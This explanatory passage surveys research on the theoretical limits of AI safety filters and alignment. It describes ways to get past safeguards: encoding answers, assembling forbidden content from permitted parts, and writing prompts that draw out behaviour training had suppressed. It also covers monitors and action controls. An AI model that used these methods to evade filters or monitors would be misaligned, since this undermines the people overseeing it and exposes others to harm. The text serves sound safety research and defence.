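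No filter can tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. A filter that could do this could also determine whether any calculation ever finishes, because someone could write a program that runs the calculation and deletes the files only if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the long history of malware that evades detection suggests that the practical problem is also hard.

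Their next argument does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and the user may know how to reverse it. A policy about meaning should forbid an encoded bomb recipe as well as a plain one, since the user gets the same information. But for any permitted text, such as a bread recipe, some code turns a forbidden text into that text. A filter that checks only the output cannot rule out that the bread recipe is an encoded bomb recipe, so it must either forbid everything or permit everything.

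This argument is valid but proves less than it seems to. A codebook in which a particular bread recipe stands for a bomb recipe already contains the bomb recipe, so its owner has nothing to gain from the model. A useful code has to work on text the user has never seen, and simple codes that do this usually produce odd-looking output. A cautious filter can withhold text it cannot read, although this would inconvenience people who work with encoded data. An exchange classifier can also look for the encoding instructions in the request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover filters that read both the request and the response.

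The third argument is that a user can assemble a forbidden whole from permitted parts. Each function in a piece of ransomware, for example, may also have a legitimate use. A filter that checks each answer separately cannot detect that one person is collecting the parts. In principle, even a system with only two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 answers, so limiting requests would be an effective defence against this extreme version.

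An attacker who asks for larger parts needs far fewer answers but has to know how they fit together. The alphabet, for instance, contains every part of a forbidden text but is no help to someone who doesn't know the order of the letters. This weakness exists in practice, since testers of Claude Fable 5.1 obtained a working exploit partly by combining material from permitted requests.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what an attacker learns from a whole series of answers. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and $p_1$ the probability afterward. The leakage is

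$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. In the researchers' tests, combining the answers to innocent-looking questions leaked more than a conventional jailbreak and triggered fewer filter warnings.

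They also describe a defence that randomly returns empty answers, more often when the potential leakage is greater. It guarantees a limit on the expected leakage to an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries. Honest users who ask about the same subjects also get empty answers, and the researchers prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee must lose some usefulness.

### Rare behaviour in trained models

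Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study enforcement during generation, where the policy works through the model's own probabilities. They describe a trained model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved part's share before the model receives a prompt. Training can make this share tiny, but a prompt can raise it again. If the prompt resembles text that the ill-behaved part would write, the model treats it as evidence that more such text should follow. Each sentence typically multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by at least $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how differently the two parts write. After $n$ sentences, the odds are about

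$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n},$$

which grows without limit unless $\alpha$ is exactly zero.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good. If the ill-behaved part always averages $\gamma$ or lower, they prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that this prompt needs a length of only

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

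sentences. For Meta's Llama models, they estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 5, the ill-behaved part begins with a share of about two in a billion, yet a prompt of five or six sentences is enough for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Training that made the behaviour another thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. So would generating 1,000 answers and delivering the best-behaved one.

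A system prompt that tells the model to behave well doesn't prevent an attack, but it forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for the well-behaved part of the model, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, but few services could restrict users to five sentences.

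Besides a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, the theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part of the model stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the well-behaved part however long the text becomes. A model that has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer may contain no such part. The theorem also doesn't apply to constrained decoding, which can reduce the probability of a banned string to zero.

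Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. The formula predicted that about three sentences would be enough to change its behaviour, and the result was similar. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. However, the test concerned attitudes such as disagreeableness, not dangerous instructions. The researchers also wrote the prompts with a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to behave badly, which an attacker cannot easily do with a closed commercial model. Later models are much harder to jailbreak. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a suitable prompt exists but not that an outsider can easily find it.

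*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterises how well any training algorithm can do with a given base model and reward, which could show developers how much room for improvement remains.

### From worst cases to deployed systems

A system that combines safeguards can avoid some of the worst cases in these proofs. If a prompt filter passes a hidden request and the model answers in plain language, an output filter can read the answer without solving a puzzle. If a long prompt draws out behaviour that training suppressed, a separate classifier can still block the result. The attacker then has to get a single request past every safeguard, for instance by having the model disguise its answer too. In Anthropic's tests, such disguises made the model considerably less accurate.

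Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that some harmful output will get through a system that combines training that makes harmful outputs less likely, without making any of them impossible, with subsequent filtering that has limited computation. In tests on several recent models, the rate of harmful output fell as the filters were allowed more queries, but it levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that the rate would stay above zero however many queries were allowed, because the researchers identified harmful outputs by keywords. A refusal to write a phishing email can contain the same keywords as the email, so some of the remaining outputs counted as harmful could be harmless.

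Developers can also give the filter access to the model's internals, so that the main assumption of Ball and colleagues' theorem no longer holds. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external filters for ignoring the information inside the model, which a probe uses. If the model decodes a hidden request to answer it, the decoded request presumably affects the model's activations, where a probe might detect it. But nobody has proved that a probe must succeed, and in 2023 Glukhov and colleagues doubted that such a guarantee would be easy to establish.

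The theorems also say little about how often failures happen. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, offer a simple way to think about the remaining risk. Suppose attackers account for a share $a$ of all uses, each attack succeeds with probability $s$, and each success causes a loss of at least $L$. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$a \times s \times L,$$

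however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. If one use in a million is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, a service with a billion uses a week delivers forbidden output to about ten attackers a week. How serious that is depends on $L$.

Practical deterrence can reduce each of these quantities without any guarantee. Account bans and identity checks lower $a$, better filters and limits on attempts lower $s$, and $L$ falls when disguises make the model less accurate. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce some kind of output.

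### Rules that a program can check

Amer and colleagues also prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. This explains why a string search perfectly enforced the ban on the word "purple" even though trained models could not. The table applies this test to several policies.

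| Policy | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| The output must not contain certain phrases | Yes, by searching the text |
| A program with a known time limit must not take a harmful action | Yes, by running it in isolation |
| An agent must not take any action on a list | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| A program with no time limit must never take a harmful action | Not by examining the code in advance |
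| The output must not contain any false statement of arithmetic | No |

If no algorithm can decide the policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Its error rate in use could still be extremely low. For any pattern of traffic, a finite list of texts covers nearly everything the model will produce, so a filter could store the correct verdict for each listed text and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text and would rarely block a permitted one. However, someone would have to determine all the verdicts, and no general method can do so.

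An exact filter also exists for any fixed policy if outputs have a maximum length, because the number of possible outputs is finite. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{4701}$ sequences of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list. Ball and colleagues' results are about this gap between the existence of a filter and the ability to run one in a reasonable time. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes also applies to outputs of limited length. It does not contradict the existence of an exact filter, because their policy depends on what the reader can decode, whereas Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts.

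For high-risk uses, Glukhov and colleagues suggest letting a model choose only from outputs that people have approved in advance. This prevents unexpected text but gives up most of what makes a language model useful. They also recommend access controls, which limit what untrusted users and documents can make a system do.

Controlling actions is often more practical than judging text. If a policy forbids an agent from transferring money, a monitor can block every transfer regardless of the reason for it. This is guaranteed only if the monitor has a complete list of forbidden actions and the agent cannot bypass the monitor. If the policy allows emails but forbids dangerous advice in them, the monitor has to interpret each email, and the guarantee no longer applies.
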